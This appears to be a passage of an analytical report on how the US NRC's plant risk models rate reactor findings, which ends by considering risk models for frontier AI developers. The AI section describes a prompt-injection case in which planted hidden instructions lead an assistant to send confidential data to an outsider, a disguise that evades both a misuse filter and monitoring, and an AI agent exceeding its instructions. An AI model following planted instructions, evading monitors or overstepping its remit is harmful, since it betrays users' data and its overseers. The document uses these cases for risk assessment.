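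A few experimental models extend beyond core damage to the containment. Ma, at the Idaho laboratory, used one for a typical American boiling water reactor to retrace the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The model already contained the main path, in which an earthquake cuts offsite power, the diesels fail and cooling eventually stops. But it did not cover hydrogen explosions or the effect of venting the containment on the release. It also classed the releases from all three damaged reactors as early, although two of them may have been late. This was a fairly easy test because Ma knew how the accident had unfolded. It gives some reassurance about the model's list of sequences, but it did not test their estimated frequencies.

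### Whose model should the NRC use?

Licensees already had models, usually more detailed than the NRC's, so the NRC was paying for a second set. In 2007 it considered using the licensees' models instead. It concluded that they were not standardised, would not support independent oversight, and would be hard to maintain because there were more than 70 of them. The industry used at least four software packages.

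The NRC reconsidered keeping its own models in 2016, when senior managers became concerned about the annual cost of SPAR. Their staff compared three options: using the licensees' models, using only the results that licensees calculated, or keeping SPAR. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) reports that the managers first dropped the option of using only licensees' results because it would compromise the agency's independence. They then dropped the option of using licensees' models after seeing preliminary costs and little interest from the industry.

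For fiscal 2019, the staff estimated that using licensee models would cost between $6.5 million and $16.9 million, compared with $5.4 million for SPAR. Much of the difference was the cost of switching. By fiscal 2025, the estimates were $4.9 million to $6.6 million for licensee models and $4.5 million for SPAR. The research office had separately estimated that switching would cost $7.9 million and that using licensee models would then cost $3.2 million a year, compared with $3 million a year for SPAR.

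These figures are not very reliable. Licensees were reluctant to share their costs, so the staff estimated labour costs from public data. The staff also did not consult the research office throughout the process and never finished the analysis. The inspector general found the practical objections to switching credible but recommended that the NRC document its position with reliable cost data. Still, neither estimate suggests that switching would have saved money. At $5.4 million a year for about 100 reactors, SPAR would cost about $54,000 per reactor a year. At the electricity price used earlier, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns that in less than an hour and a half.

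The stronger arguments for separate models concern the NRC's control over them. An NRC commissioner argued in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) that the agency's experts need models they know thoroughly and can modify, as a second line of defence against flaws in the licensees' models. The commissioner added that some licensee models would not meet the NRC's needs, and that relying on licensees' models would involve the agency much more in developing and maintaining those models. The staff also noted that the SPAR models make it easier to study one problem across many plants.

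Industry representatives wanted risk estimates to be more realistic. Some nuclear professionals considered SPAR conservative, meaning it tended to overstate risk. In January 2017 one licensee asked the NRC to judge a deficiency with the licensee's own model whenever that model differed significantly from SPAR, was more detailed, and had passed peer review. The request is reasonable if the extra detail is correct. If SPAR leaves out a backup pump that works, the licensee may face a penalty for a risk that does not exist.

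The NRC staff replied that a less detailed model is not necessarily conservative, and that most disagreements came from assumptions and inputs, not from the models themselves. They are clearly right on the first point, because leaving out a backup pump raises the risk estimate but leaving out a way for the pump to fail lowers it. The second point also weakens the case for deferring to the more detailed model, since adding detail does not resolve a dispute about how likely operators are to act in time.

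Another concern was that licensee models can contain proprietary calculations and software methods, which could harm a company commercially if they leaked. NRC managers thought this problem could be overcome, because the agency regularly handles confidential information. The industry preferred to send the NRC its results instead of its models. But a regulator that receives only results cannot change an assumption and see how the results change. The NRC accepted the same limitation with the IPEs.

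The NRC is independent of licensees, but it can still have a stake in the results of its analyses. One of its performance goals in 2003 was to have no more than one significant precursor a year. Davis-Besse was already a candidate, and the Point Beach fault counted as two precursors because it affected two reactors. A higher estimate for Point Beach could therefore have made the NRC miss its target. There is no sign that this influenced the analysis, but the conflict of interest is a good reason to let licensees and other outsiders examine the regulator's model too.

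### Spain's regulator makes the same choice

Spain's nuclear regulator, the Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear, also decided to build its own models, with the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. Herrero-Otero, Meléndez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Application Of The Generic And Specific SPAR-CSN Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* that licensees' models contain so many assumptions that a regulator has great difficulty doing sound analysis with them. The team included regulator staff, so this is partly the regulator's own case for the project.

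They first built a generic model for Westinghouse plants with three coolant loops, then adapted it to one Spanish plant. Both versions have the same 14 main event trees and 18 systems. They used published American data for equipment failures, so they didn't have to rely on the short record of Spain's few reactors.

The team ran both the generic and the plant-specific models on two real events. For the 2011 earthquake that cut offsite power to the North Anna plant in Virginia, the generic model put the chance of core damage at 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ and the plant-specific model put it at 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, mainly because the specific model included room cooler failures that the generic one left out. For the other event, a failed backup feedwater pump after an automatic shutdown, the specific model's estimate was about two and a half times the generic one's, because it assigned a higher probability to operators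 making several related errors. These results are evidence against assuming that simplified models overstate risk.

### The program in 2026

The NRC has kept both the precursor program and SPAR. Its 2025 exhibit *From Data to Decisions* presented SPAR as part of building a modern, risk-informed regulator, and the agency released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* on 16 June 2026.

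In March the NRC (2026) also adopted a leaner oversight process with streamlined inspections. This may have little effect on the number of precursors it finds, since licensees filed event reports for nine of the ten in 2024. The rule changes proposed in July could matter more. If licensees can alter their plants without prior approval, based on their own accepted PRAs, a separate NRC model would help the agency notice when an alteration has added more risk than the licensee calculated. That would work only if someone had updated the NRC's model to include the alteration.

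## How does a plant model turn an inspection finding into a rating?

Since April 2000 the NRC has rated inspection findings at operating reactors by colour, from Green (the least serious) through White and Yellow to Red. It chooses the colour using the Significance Determination Process (SDP), which is part of the wider Reactor Oversight Process. The colours and statistics on each plant's performance determine how closely the NRC watches a licensee, including whether it sends extra inspectors. King (2026) recounts in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that the agency's earlier grading system had a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective.

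For faults in the equipment that prevents core damage, the colour depends mainly on ΔCDF, the increase in core damage frequency attributed to the finding. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives these thresholds:

| Colour | ΔCDF per year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 10⁻⁶ or less | Very low |
| White | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Low |
| Yellow | Above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | Moderate |
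| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ | High |

The thresholds for large early releases are ten times stricter than those for core damage. Findings about security, emergency planning and workers' radiation doses have their own procedures. The NRC has no risk models of spent fuel pools, so its staff use qualitative criteria to rate serious findings about them.

### Calculating the increase

The inspector first has to identify what the licensee did wrong and show that it was the proximate cause of the fault. If a pump breaks because of a bad maintenance procedure, the deficiency is the procedure, not the broken pump. If the licensee did nothing wrong, the NRC doesn't give the failure a colour rating, because it treats the failure as part of the plant's baseline risk.

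From there, the calculation works much as it does for broken equipment in the precursor program. The analyst sets the equipment to "failed" in the plant model and scales the rise in core damage frequency by the exposure time:

ΔCDF = (frequency with the fault − baseline frequency) × days of exposure ÷ 365

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) describes the same calculation as a weighted average over a year, less the baseline. (Its printed formula gives both parts of the year the same weight, which must be a misprint.)

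Consider an imaginary plant with a baseline of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Poor maintenance instructions let oil leak from one of its diesel generators, which could not have run in an emergency. With that diesel failed, the model gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, an increase of 10⁻⁴. If the diesel was out of action for 30 days, the result is White:

10⁻⁴ × 30/365 ≈ 8.2 × 10⁻⁶

If it was out of action for 45 days, the result is Yellow:

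10⁻⁴ × 45/365 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵

The colour changes at 36.5 days, and the exposure time may be hard to establish. Suppose workers last ran the diesel successfully 44 days before it failed a test, and then spent a day repairing it. Repair time counts, so the exposure was 45 days if the leak disabled the diesel right after that last successful run. If the oil took 15 days to drain, the exposure was 30 days. If nobody recorded the oil level, the colour depends on an engineer's estimate of how fast the oil leaked.

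Some deficiencies cause an accident's initiating event, as when a maintenance error cuts offsite power. In these cases, the analyst calculates the probability of core damage as in the precursor program and subtracts the baseline probability.

### Faults that overlap

The precursor program counts all the faults that existed at the same time, but the SDP counts only those that the deficiency caused. If bad maintenance broke one diesel while the other was out for a planned overhaul, the SDP analyst gives the second diesel its average availability, even though it was unavailable. The NRC does this because it thinks the rating should reflect the licensee's performance, not the state the plant happened to be in. That is a fair way to grade a company, but the colour therefore does not measure how close the plant came to an accident.

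The rule has a stranger effect when two deficiencies overlap. At the two-diesel plant from earlier sections, suppose both diesels were broken for the same 30 days. If one bad procedure disabled both, the analyst assesses them together. Every loss of offsite power would then become a blackout, and the finding is Red:

0.03 × 0.1 × 30/365 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁴

If two unrelated mistakes disabled the diesels, the analyst assesses each diesel as though the other were in its normal state. Each finding then comes to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, just inside Yellow, although the physical danger was the same in both cases.

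The NRC adds up a plant's findings in a later step, when it decides how to respond. But the sum of two increases of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is less than a tenth of the true combined increase, because the danger comes from the two faults occurring together. The NRC can correct for this only through the judgement of its staff, who may depart from the standard response if they think it is wrong for the case.

### From the inspector to the panel

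Inspectors use screening questions to identify findings that are clearly Green. *The Significance Determination Process for Findings At-Power* (NRC, 2020) requires a detailed evaluation if a fault in one of several parallel sets of safety equipment lasted longer than the plant's technical specifications allow for repairs. A diesel with a 72-hour limit would need one after three days. This screen works well for the imaginary plant, where the finding would turn White after about 3.7 days. A licensee approved to calculate longer repair times cannot use them here, because the NRC screens against the original limit.

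The NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020) reports a test of the original questions against precursors from 1996. All 13 that occurred at plants running at power went on to a detailed evaluation. This suggests that the questions catch the kinds of events the NRC already knew to be serious, but the sample is small and comes from a single year.

A senior reactor analyst normally evaluates the finding in detail using the plant's SPAR model, and another analyst reviews the evaluation. The NRC created the senior reactor analyst post in 1995, and experienced inspectors need 18 to 24 months of training to qualify. A panel of NRC managers then chooses a preliminary colour. If the colour is above Green, the licensee can respond in writing or at a public conference before the panel makes its final decision, and can sometimes appeal afterwards. The NRC aims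 to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

The staff need a reasonable basis for each assumption, though not proof, and may not choose pessimistic assumptions merely because they are uncertain. The panel also considers qualitative evidence, so the NRC calls the process risk-informed. In its 2021 technical basis, the NRC concedes that the process might look risk-based because so much depends on the number. It answers that people who know the plant examine the assumptions behind that number. Outsiders are less able to do so because the agency has restricted public access to the plant models since the attacks of September 2001.

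### The notebooks

Inspectors originally did more of the risk estimation themselves. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government laboratory in New York, worked with the NRC to produce a notebook of tables and worksheets for each plant. It developed the first versions in fiscal 2001, according to the laboratory's *Support for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission US Reactor Inspection Program*.

Inspectors looked up the broken equipment in a table showing what else depended on it and which initiating events it mattered for. Another table gave the likelihood of each event during the exposure time. Worksheets then listed the accident sequences the fault made more likely. The notebooks expressed probabilities as powers of ten, so inspectors could add exponents instead of multiplying. If an event scored 2 (a probability of about 10⁻²) and the remaining safeguards scored 3 and 1, the sequence scored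 6, or about 10⁻⁶.

The NRC's *Technical Basis for At Power Significance Determination Process* (2007) explains that the notebooks allowed for variation in the inputs by counting a sequence of the order of 10⁻⁵ as 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. By the same rule, three sequences that each scored 6 would together reach 10⁻⁵. The notebooks also treated any exposure longer than 30 days as a full year, so a 31-day fault got almost 12 times the figure an exact calculation would give. Such rough figures are acceptable for deciding which findings need a closer look, but too crude for choosing the final colour.

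The notebooks are the most direct link between Generic Letter 88-20 and the rating of findings, because the first versions came from licensees' IPE submissions. The NRC later compared the notebooks with licensees' own PRAs and used newer plant information to produce a second version. A third version made assumptions more consistent between similar plants. The notebooks still took most of their modelling assumptions from the licensees' PRAs, and the NRC did not check those assumptions with separate analyses of each plant. The NRC also used IPE information in its tool for rating findings by large early releases, which largely left out earthquakes and fires.

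### An analyst's dissent

In November 2001 Troy Pruett, a senior reactor analyst at the NRC, filed a formal dissent against the notebooks, arguing that they did not ensure safety, used staff time badly and burdened licensees. He wanted the NRC to stop using and developing them. The head of the reactor regulation office disagreed, and Pruett appealed.

*Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) Concerning the Significance Determination Process* (Johnson, 2002) gives the conclusions of the three-member panel that heard the appeal. Two years after the SDP began, the NRC had compared only about 18 of 77 notebooks with licensees' models. The notebooks could understate a finding's importance, and inspectors needed so much help from analysts that the notebooks saved little work. The panel still refused to recommend abandoning them. It thought the SDP as a whole rated findings appropriately, partly because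 analysts checked the results extensively.

The panel's most basic criticism was that the notebooks gave a single number without a range. Their inputs were accurate only to the nearest power of ten, and the probabilities of human error were especially uncertain. The panel therefore questioned whether the difference between an increase of 10⁻⁶ and one of 10⁻⁵, the lower and upper limits of the White band, meant much.

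The diesel example shows why a range matters. Suppose the estimate of 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ has a 90% chance of being within a factor of five of the true figure, with the uncertainty following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The true figure then has about a 42% chance of being above 10⁻⁵, in which case the finding should be Yellow or Red. For an estimate in the middle of the White band, the chance is only about 12%, but a manager who sees only "White" cannot tell the two cases apart.

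The panel recommended uncertainty analysis for important decisions, though not for Green findings. It also wanted the NRC to check that its tools and the licensees' models agreed on the leading accident sequences as well as the totals, and to arrange an independent review of the licensees' PRAs used in the comparison. It suggested SPAR as an alternative to the notebooks if the software became easier to use.

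The NRC had already begun an improvement program and set up a staff focus group. By October 2006, its *Significance Determination Process Basis Document* (2006) had a section on uncertainty. In the 2021 version, the agency relies on the width of the colour bands, staff understanding of the most important assumptions, and openness about what the analysis leaves out. That section does not tell analysts to calculate a range for important findings, so the NRC appears to have accepted the criticism without fully adopting the remedy.

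Wide bands do not help when an estimate falls near an edge, as in the diesel example. A better defence is that the NRC uses the rating mainly to decide how much more to inspect, after the deficiency has occurred and usually after the licensee has corrected it. This limited purpose is also the NRC's reason for holding SPAR to a looser standard than licensees' models.

The NRC eventually dropped the notebooks because they became less accurate as licensees modified their plants, and because it was already maintaining SPAR models that could do the job. SPAR models represent individual components, while the notebooks treated a whole set of pumps and valves as one item. By July 2012 the NRC had archived the notebooks and moved to SPAR (NRC, 2012). The move also shifted the calculation from inspectors to analysts. The NRC worried that people without the training would accept a computer model's results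 without understanding them.

### Two estimates of the same finding

Better software did not settle whether the NRC's estimate or the licensee's was right. Lochbaum (2015), in *Atomic Speedometers*, compared the two for Yellow and Red findings since 2000. He presented the figures as car speeds, with the licensee always at 55 miles per hour. Dividing the NRC's speed by 55 gives the ratio between the estimates:

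| Finding | NRC estimate ÷ licensee estimate |
|---|---|
| Oconee, standby shutdown facility | 2 |
| Indian Point 2, steam generator tube leak | 4.3 |
| Browns Ferry, heat-removal valve ("high") | 4.4 |
| Palo Verde, voids in emergency cooling pipes | 6.6 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, flooding | 6.9 |
| Fort Calhoun, trip contactor | 7.1 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped stator, Unit 1 | 12.5 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped stator, Unit 2 | 15.6 |
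| Fort Calhoun, flooding | 38 |
| Monticello, flooding | 40 |
| Browns Ferry, heat-removal valve ("low") | 100 |
| Watts Bar, flooding | 779 |

The NRC's estimate was higher in all 12 entries. Lochbaum concluded that the models were useless for regulatory decisions until they agreed more closely.

The gap between the NRC's estimate and the licensee's can be large enough to change a finding's rating. If the NRC rates a finding Yellow and its estimate is more than ten times the licensee's, the licensee's estimate falls in a lower band. Six of the 12 entries have a gap that large.

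But Lochbaum's selection of findings exaggerates the pattern. He looked only at findings the NRC had rated Yellow or Red, which will tend to include those whose risk it overestimated. Suppose a finding's true ΔCDF is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the NRC and the licensee are each equally likely to overestimate or underestimate it by a factor of three. The finding enters the list only if the NRC overestimates it, at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The licensee's figure will then be either the same or nine times lower, although neither side is biased. Lochbaum also leaves out Davis-Besse, the site of the NRC's most recent significant precursor, without explaining why.

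Selection could explain some of the smaller gaps, but hardly a factor of 779. Three of the four largest gaps involve flooding. Severe floods are rare, so analysts have little data on them, and in 2015 most SPAR models did not yet include external hazards. The largest disagreements may therefore come more from flood estimates than from how well the models represent pumps and valves. Licensees also had a reason to argue for low estimates, since a lower colour means less scrutiny.

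Lochbaum's comparison is good evidence that a serious rating should not rest on one model's estimate alone, but it does not show which side was right. Under the NRC's guidance, staff should understand the main reasons for a disagreement before choosing a result, and should not automatically accept even the most detailed model. That is the right approach, though it takes time and leaves room for dispute.

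### The rules in 2026

On 25 March 2026 the Commission approved two changes to the oversight process (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). One concerns the test for whether a deficiency is more than minor, which it must be before an inspector can assign it a colour. Staff had long complained that this test was subjective. The NRC revised it and moved it into the SDP documents, which it reissued on 30 April. The main chapter took effect on 18 May.

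Some deficiencies that would once have been rated Green will now count as minor and receive no colour. Licensees must still correct any violations. At least one staff member formally objected to the new screening, but the NRC has not published the objection.

The NRC did not change how it evaluates findings that might be above Green. The diesel finding would still be White after 30 days and Yellow after 45.

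The other change will probably affect serious findings more. The NRC is cutting the hours of its baseline inspections, the ones it performs at every plant, by 38%. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, this includes savings made in 2025 and savings in security inspections that are still only proposed. King gives the previous requirement as 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two pressurized water reactors, so a 38% cut would leave about 1,250 hours. Each site will keep at least two resident inspectors. The staff had proposed a yearly team inspection of engineering, but it will take place every three years.

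Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) quotes Nieh, the NRC's chairman, saying that the changes "right-size" oversight and reflect the industry's safety performance. King reports that the average number of findings above Green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014. Annual precursors have fallen by about 60% since 2000, and reactor shutdowns by roughly half. The staff attribute much of the drop in serious findings to plant modifications, and some to a re-evaluation of the thresholds for security findings.

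Less inspection is unlikely to explain the trend, because baseline hours had fallen by only 7% since 2000. But a plant model can rate only the faults that someone finds, and the NRC achieved that record with nearly the original amount of inspection. The record is therefore weaker evidence of what will happen after a much larger cut.

The NRC is eliminating its separate inspection procedure for flood protection and moving the contents into its procedures on bad weather and equipment alignment. King says the resident inspectors' procedures that the agency is eliminating have generally found few problems. Yet four of Lochbaum's 12 entries involved flooding, so flooding problems may be rare but serious. Lochbaum does not say which inspections found them, and the two remaining procedures may be enough.

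The Commission told its staff to assess the combined effect of these and other regulatory changes within two years of the final rules resulting from the 2025 executive order. It also said the staff could adjust the inspection program again if safety declined significantly.

### From the letter to the rating

It took almost 24 years to get from the generic letter to the routine use of SPAR models in place of the notebooks:

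| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1988 | The NRC asks every plant for an IPE |
| 1995 | The Commission adopts its policy on wider use of PRA, and the NRC creates the post of senior reactor analyst |
| 1997 | The NRC publishes its final review of the IPEs |
| March 1999 | NRC staff describe a method for rating licensees' deficiencies by risk |
| April 2000 | The Reactor Oversight Process and its colour ratings begin |
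| Fiscal 2001 | Brookhaven and the NRC develop the first notebooks from the IPEs |
| June 2002 | The dissent panel criticises estimates that lack an uncertainty analysis |
| November 2007 | The NRC publishes the technical basis for the third version of the notebooks |
| July 2012 | New procedures take effect, with SPAR models replacing the notebooks |

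## What would a risk model of a frontier AI developer contain?

An inspector would need an AI risk model to rate the seriousness of a broken safeguard at a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An AI risk model is a structured set of scenarios leading from an AI system to serious harm, with an estimated likelihood for each step. Researchers have published methods for building such models and some first results for cyberattacks. Most parts of a nuclear plant's risk model have a plausible counterpart in AI, but there is no agreed end state equivalent to core damage. The most detailed AI risk models so far also leave out the developer's safeguards, which the inspector would be checking.

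### Translating the parts

| Part of the model | At a nuclear plant | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit modelled | One plant | One AI model with its products, its safeguards and its uses inside the company |
| Initiating event | Loss of offsite power | A serious attempt at misuse, theft of the AI model, or an AI agent exceeding its instructions |
| Safeguards in sequence | Two diesel generators, then restoring power | A filter on requests, then monitoring of accounts, then action by staff |
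| Shared cause of failure | Contaminated fuel | A disguise that fools both the filter and the monitoring |
| End state | Core damage | No agreed equivalent |

Deciding what a risk model should cover is harder for an AI developer than for a power plant. The public might use an AI model through a filtered chat service while the developer's engineers run it with fewer restrictions to write software or test its limits. These uses can lead to harm in different ways and have different safeguards, so each needs its own event trees. The risk also depends on what other developers offer. A broken filter adds little to the total risk if the users it would have blocked can get the same help elsewhere, whereas a broken diesel generator at a power plant adds the same risk regardless of what happens at other plants.

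The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already advises developers to describe threat scenarios in detail, including the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. Such a description contains most of an event tree, including the initiating event and the steps that follow, but not the probabilities.

Fault trees are harder to apply to AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that analysts can calculate how often a power system fails from the failure rates of its generators and breakers, but cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. They compare modelling an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. A pump endangers a plant only when it fails, but an AI system can also do harm by working well, as when it helps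 a criminal write convincing fraudulent emails. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to look for harm from competence as well as incompetence, and from combinations of the two, such as skilful planning with a poor grasp of side effects.

This objection applies mainly to the AI model. Access controls, logs, alarms and the barriers around a test environment are more conventional systems, and an analyst could probably draw useful fault trees for them. If a filter is itself an AI model, the analyst would have to estimate its failure rate by testing it as a whole.

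A deeper problem is that a risk model of an AI developer lacks a clear end state. Plant analysts can stop at core damage, which is physically well defined and comes before almost every large release of radioactivity. Aviation analysts have a similar end state in failures that prevent safe flight and landing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) cites the American rule that such failures must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

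AI has no such bottleneck, because the harms it could cause, such as fraud, power cuts and epidemics, have little in common physically. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, suggests estimating the probability that harm exceeds a chosen threshold within a set time. This is workable, but somebody has to choose the threshold and decide how to compare money with deaths. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says thresholds for extreme cyber risk are inherently hard to set, since attackers find new vulnerabilities while defenders patch old ones, and the same AI capability can help either side.

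A regulator could choose an earlier event as its end state, such as an AI model giving full help with a serious attack without anyone noticing. Analysts would then not have to estimate what the attacker did next, just as they do not have to model the weather's effect on a radioactive release in a Level I PRA, which stops at core damage. However, undetected help would vary more in severity than core damage, which is always grave, because the help could go to an incompetent fraudster or to a hostile state.

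### A misuse scenario in numbers

Consider an imaginary developer whose AI model could help with a serious attack. All the figures are invented. People make 100 serious attempts a year to misuse the model. A filter misses 2% of them, and monitoring misses 20% of those that get past the filter. If both fail, there is a 1% chance that serious harm follows. The frequency of harm is:

100 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.004 a year

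That is once in 250 years. Now suppose an inspector finds that someone left the monitoring switched off for 30 days. With monitoring set to "failed", the frequency is 0.02 a year, so the finding adds:

(0.02 − 0.004) × 30/365 ≈ 0.0013

So far this calculation has the same form as the diesel one, but a shared cause of failure complicates it. Suppose half of the attempts that beat the filter use a disguise that also gets past the monitoring. The frequency of harm triples to 0.012 a year, but the outage now adds only about 0.0007, because the monitoring misses the disguised attempts even when it is running. An analyst who overlooked the disguise would understate the developer's total risk and overstate the importance of the finding.

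Unlike grid failures, attackers also react to safeguards. A broken diesel generator doesn't make a storm more likely, but people who notice that nobody is closing their accounts may try more often and tell others. If attempts ran at five times the usual rate during the outage, the finding would add about 0.008, six times the original estimate. Nuclear practice offers little help with this because the NRC left sabotage out of its plant examinations.

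Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each disguised message has an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone who sends 50 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The analyst has to decide whether an "attempt" means one message or one person's whole campaign, and then measure the filter on the same basis.

The largest difficulty is that nobody knows some of these inputs to within a factor of ten. If the number of attempts and the chance of harm could each be ten times higher or lower, the risk added by the 30-day outage could be anywhere from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

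The two inputs are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻², which is still a factor of nearly 700. The NRC's thresholds span a factor of 100 from the bottom of White to the bottom of Red. Those thresholds are for core damage and can't be applied directly to AI misuse, but if a regulator centred a scale of the same width on this finding, the plausible range would include every colour.

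Comparisons between findings are much more reliable. If the filter rather than the monitoring had been off for 30 days, the added risk would be about 0.016, 12 times as much. That ratio stays the same whether there are 10 attempts a year or 1,000, and whether the chance of harm is 0.1% or 10%, because both inputs cancel out. The Lewis group's review supports a similar distinction for nuclear PRAs. The ranking may be enough for an inspector deciding which of two faults a developer should fix first.

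### A method with wide bands

Wisakanto and her colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment have proposed the broadest method. Assessors go through a long list covering an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item they write scenarios, working forward from the system or backward from a harm. In one example, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions among the files that an AI assistant searches. The assistant retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider.

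Assessors then place each outcome in one of six severity bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and one of nine likelihood bands, from at least one in ten to less than one in a trillion. They base their estimates on test results and other data where these exist, and on structured judgement elsewhere. Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands to avoid false precision, which is sensible for events that have never happened. But if a safeguard's failure doubles the likelihood of a scenario, the scenario may well stay in the same band, so the method is poorly suited to measuring the effect of one finding.

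A plant model adds up the frequencies of accident sequences to get the core damage frequency, whereas this method's headline score is the highest risk level assigned to any scenario. The headline can therefore understate the total risk. If there are twenty independent and equally severe scenarios, each with a 1-in-500 chance, there is about a 4% chance that at least one occurs, but the headline would reflect only the 1-in-500. A separate table shows how many scenarios fall in each risk band, so a careful reader could notice the difference. The estimates for individual scenarios are cautious, because when team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and then use the highest remaining estimate.

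Experts in risk assessment reviewed the framework and commented on its workflow and the consistency of its estimates. Their review helps check whether people can apply the framework, but it can't show whether the estimates are right. At publication, the tool was an early test version in a spreadsheet, and users had only begun to try it.

### Nine cyberattack scenarios

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed a more quantitative method, which a paper by Murray and colleagues sets out in six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into measurable factors and estimate what the risk would be without AI. They then pick an indicator of AI capability, such as a test score, ask experts how the factors would change at each score, and combine the answers. The method is meant to produce a claim that can be checked, such as the probability that annual damage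 will exceed a certain sum.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply this to nine scenarios. They range from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to espionage by a leading state, and include ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, and attacks on electricity networks. For each scenario:

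expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimate the chance of success by listing the steps an attacker must complete, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK, and multiplying the probabilities of each step given the previous one. They decided against modelling a typical company network in detail, which would have been closer to a fault tree, because real networks vary, data on specific ones are scarce, and experts would have had to supply too many numbers.

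Even modest help from AI at each step of such a chain can double the attack's chance of success. If an attack has five steps that each succeed 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. Raising each step to 70% increases this to about 17%. A more capable AI model can improve several steps at once, so it acts as a shared cause on the attacker's side. Errors in the estimates can also be shared across steps, because an expert who overrates AI will probably do so at every step. Murray and colleagues allow for this by drawing all the inputs for each simulated result from the same expert.

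The baseline for ransomware against small companies shows where the numbers come from. The researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", groups and individuals who attack with ransomware supplied by others, and assumed that about 200 were teams of roughly ten people. Further assumptions about their victims and methods reduced this to about 10 teams, with a range of 1 to 40. One calculation put each team's attempts at 150 a year, based on how much work ten people can do. Another gave 350, based on past successes, and a third gave 400, based on how often a team would need to be paid to stay motivated. The researchers settled on 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500.

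Multiplying the central figures gives 2,000 attempts a year. Multiplying the low ends gives 75, and the high ends 20,000. The last two results combine extremes, but the range covers only the risk before anyone has estimated what AI adds. Defining an attempt was difficult here too. One published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 would imply about 160,000 a year for each person involved, which the team found incredibly high. The team suspected that such counts include every fraudulent email or automated scan.

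To estimate the effect of AI, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave 50 sets of estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. The experts then discussed their reasoning and estimated again. The spread of estimates was much wider for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

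Nine people could not do this for every scenario, so the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts for the other eight. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of how much AI increased total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Most of the published results therefore depend on a method whose estimates differed substantially from those of human experts when the two were compared.

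In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, it fell. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. However, they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. If the baseline has a long tail of very costly attacks, trimming that tail lowers the average even if nobody has argued that such attacks will become rarer. Part of the apparent drop is therefore probably an artefact of the method, much as some differences between plants in the IPEs came from modelling assumptions.

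Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, because they had no independent data linking test scores to real attacks and could compare estimates only with other estimates. But they argue that publishing numbers lets experts find out exactly where they disagree. For example, someone who thinks the ransomware baseline should assume 50 such teams can change that one input and see how the result changes.

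The greatest limitation for an inspector is that these risk models contain no safeguards, so they can't show how much risk would change if a developer's filter failed. They assume attackers have full use of the AI system, either because they have bypassed its protections or because they are using a freely downloadable one with the protections removed. The team justifies this by noting that determined users could still bypass the safeguards of leading systems, and says a factor for access could be added later. The simplification is fair for estimating what attackers could do with a capability, but it leaves the developer largely out of the model. The team also did not model defenders who adopt AI in response, which would tend to make its estimates too high.

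### Putting the safeguards back

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes testing the components of a developer's misuse safeguards separately and then combining the results, because testing them all together is often impractical. The results feed into an "uplift model", which estimates how far the safeguards would discourage real misuse. An analyst could change the performance of one component and recalculate, which is close to what rating a finding requires. The weak point is combining the results, because separate tests might show that a filter misses 2% of misuse attempts and monitoring misses 20% without revealing that the same disguise gets past both. Testers would also have to check whether monitoring catches the attempts that the filter misses.

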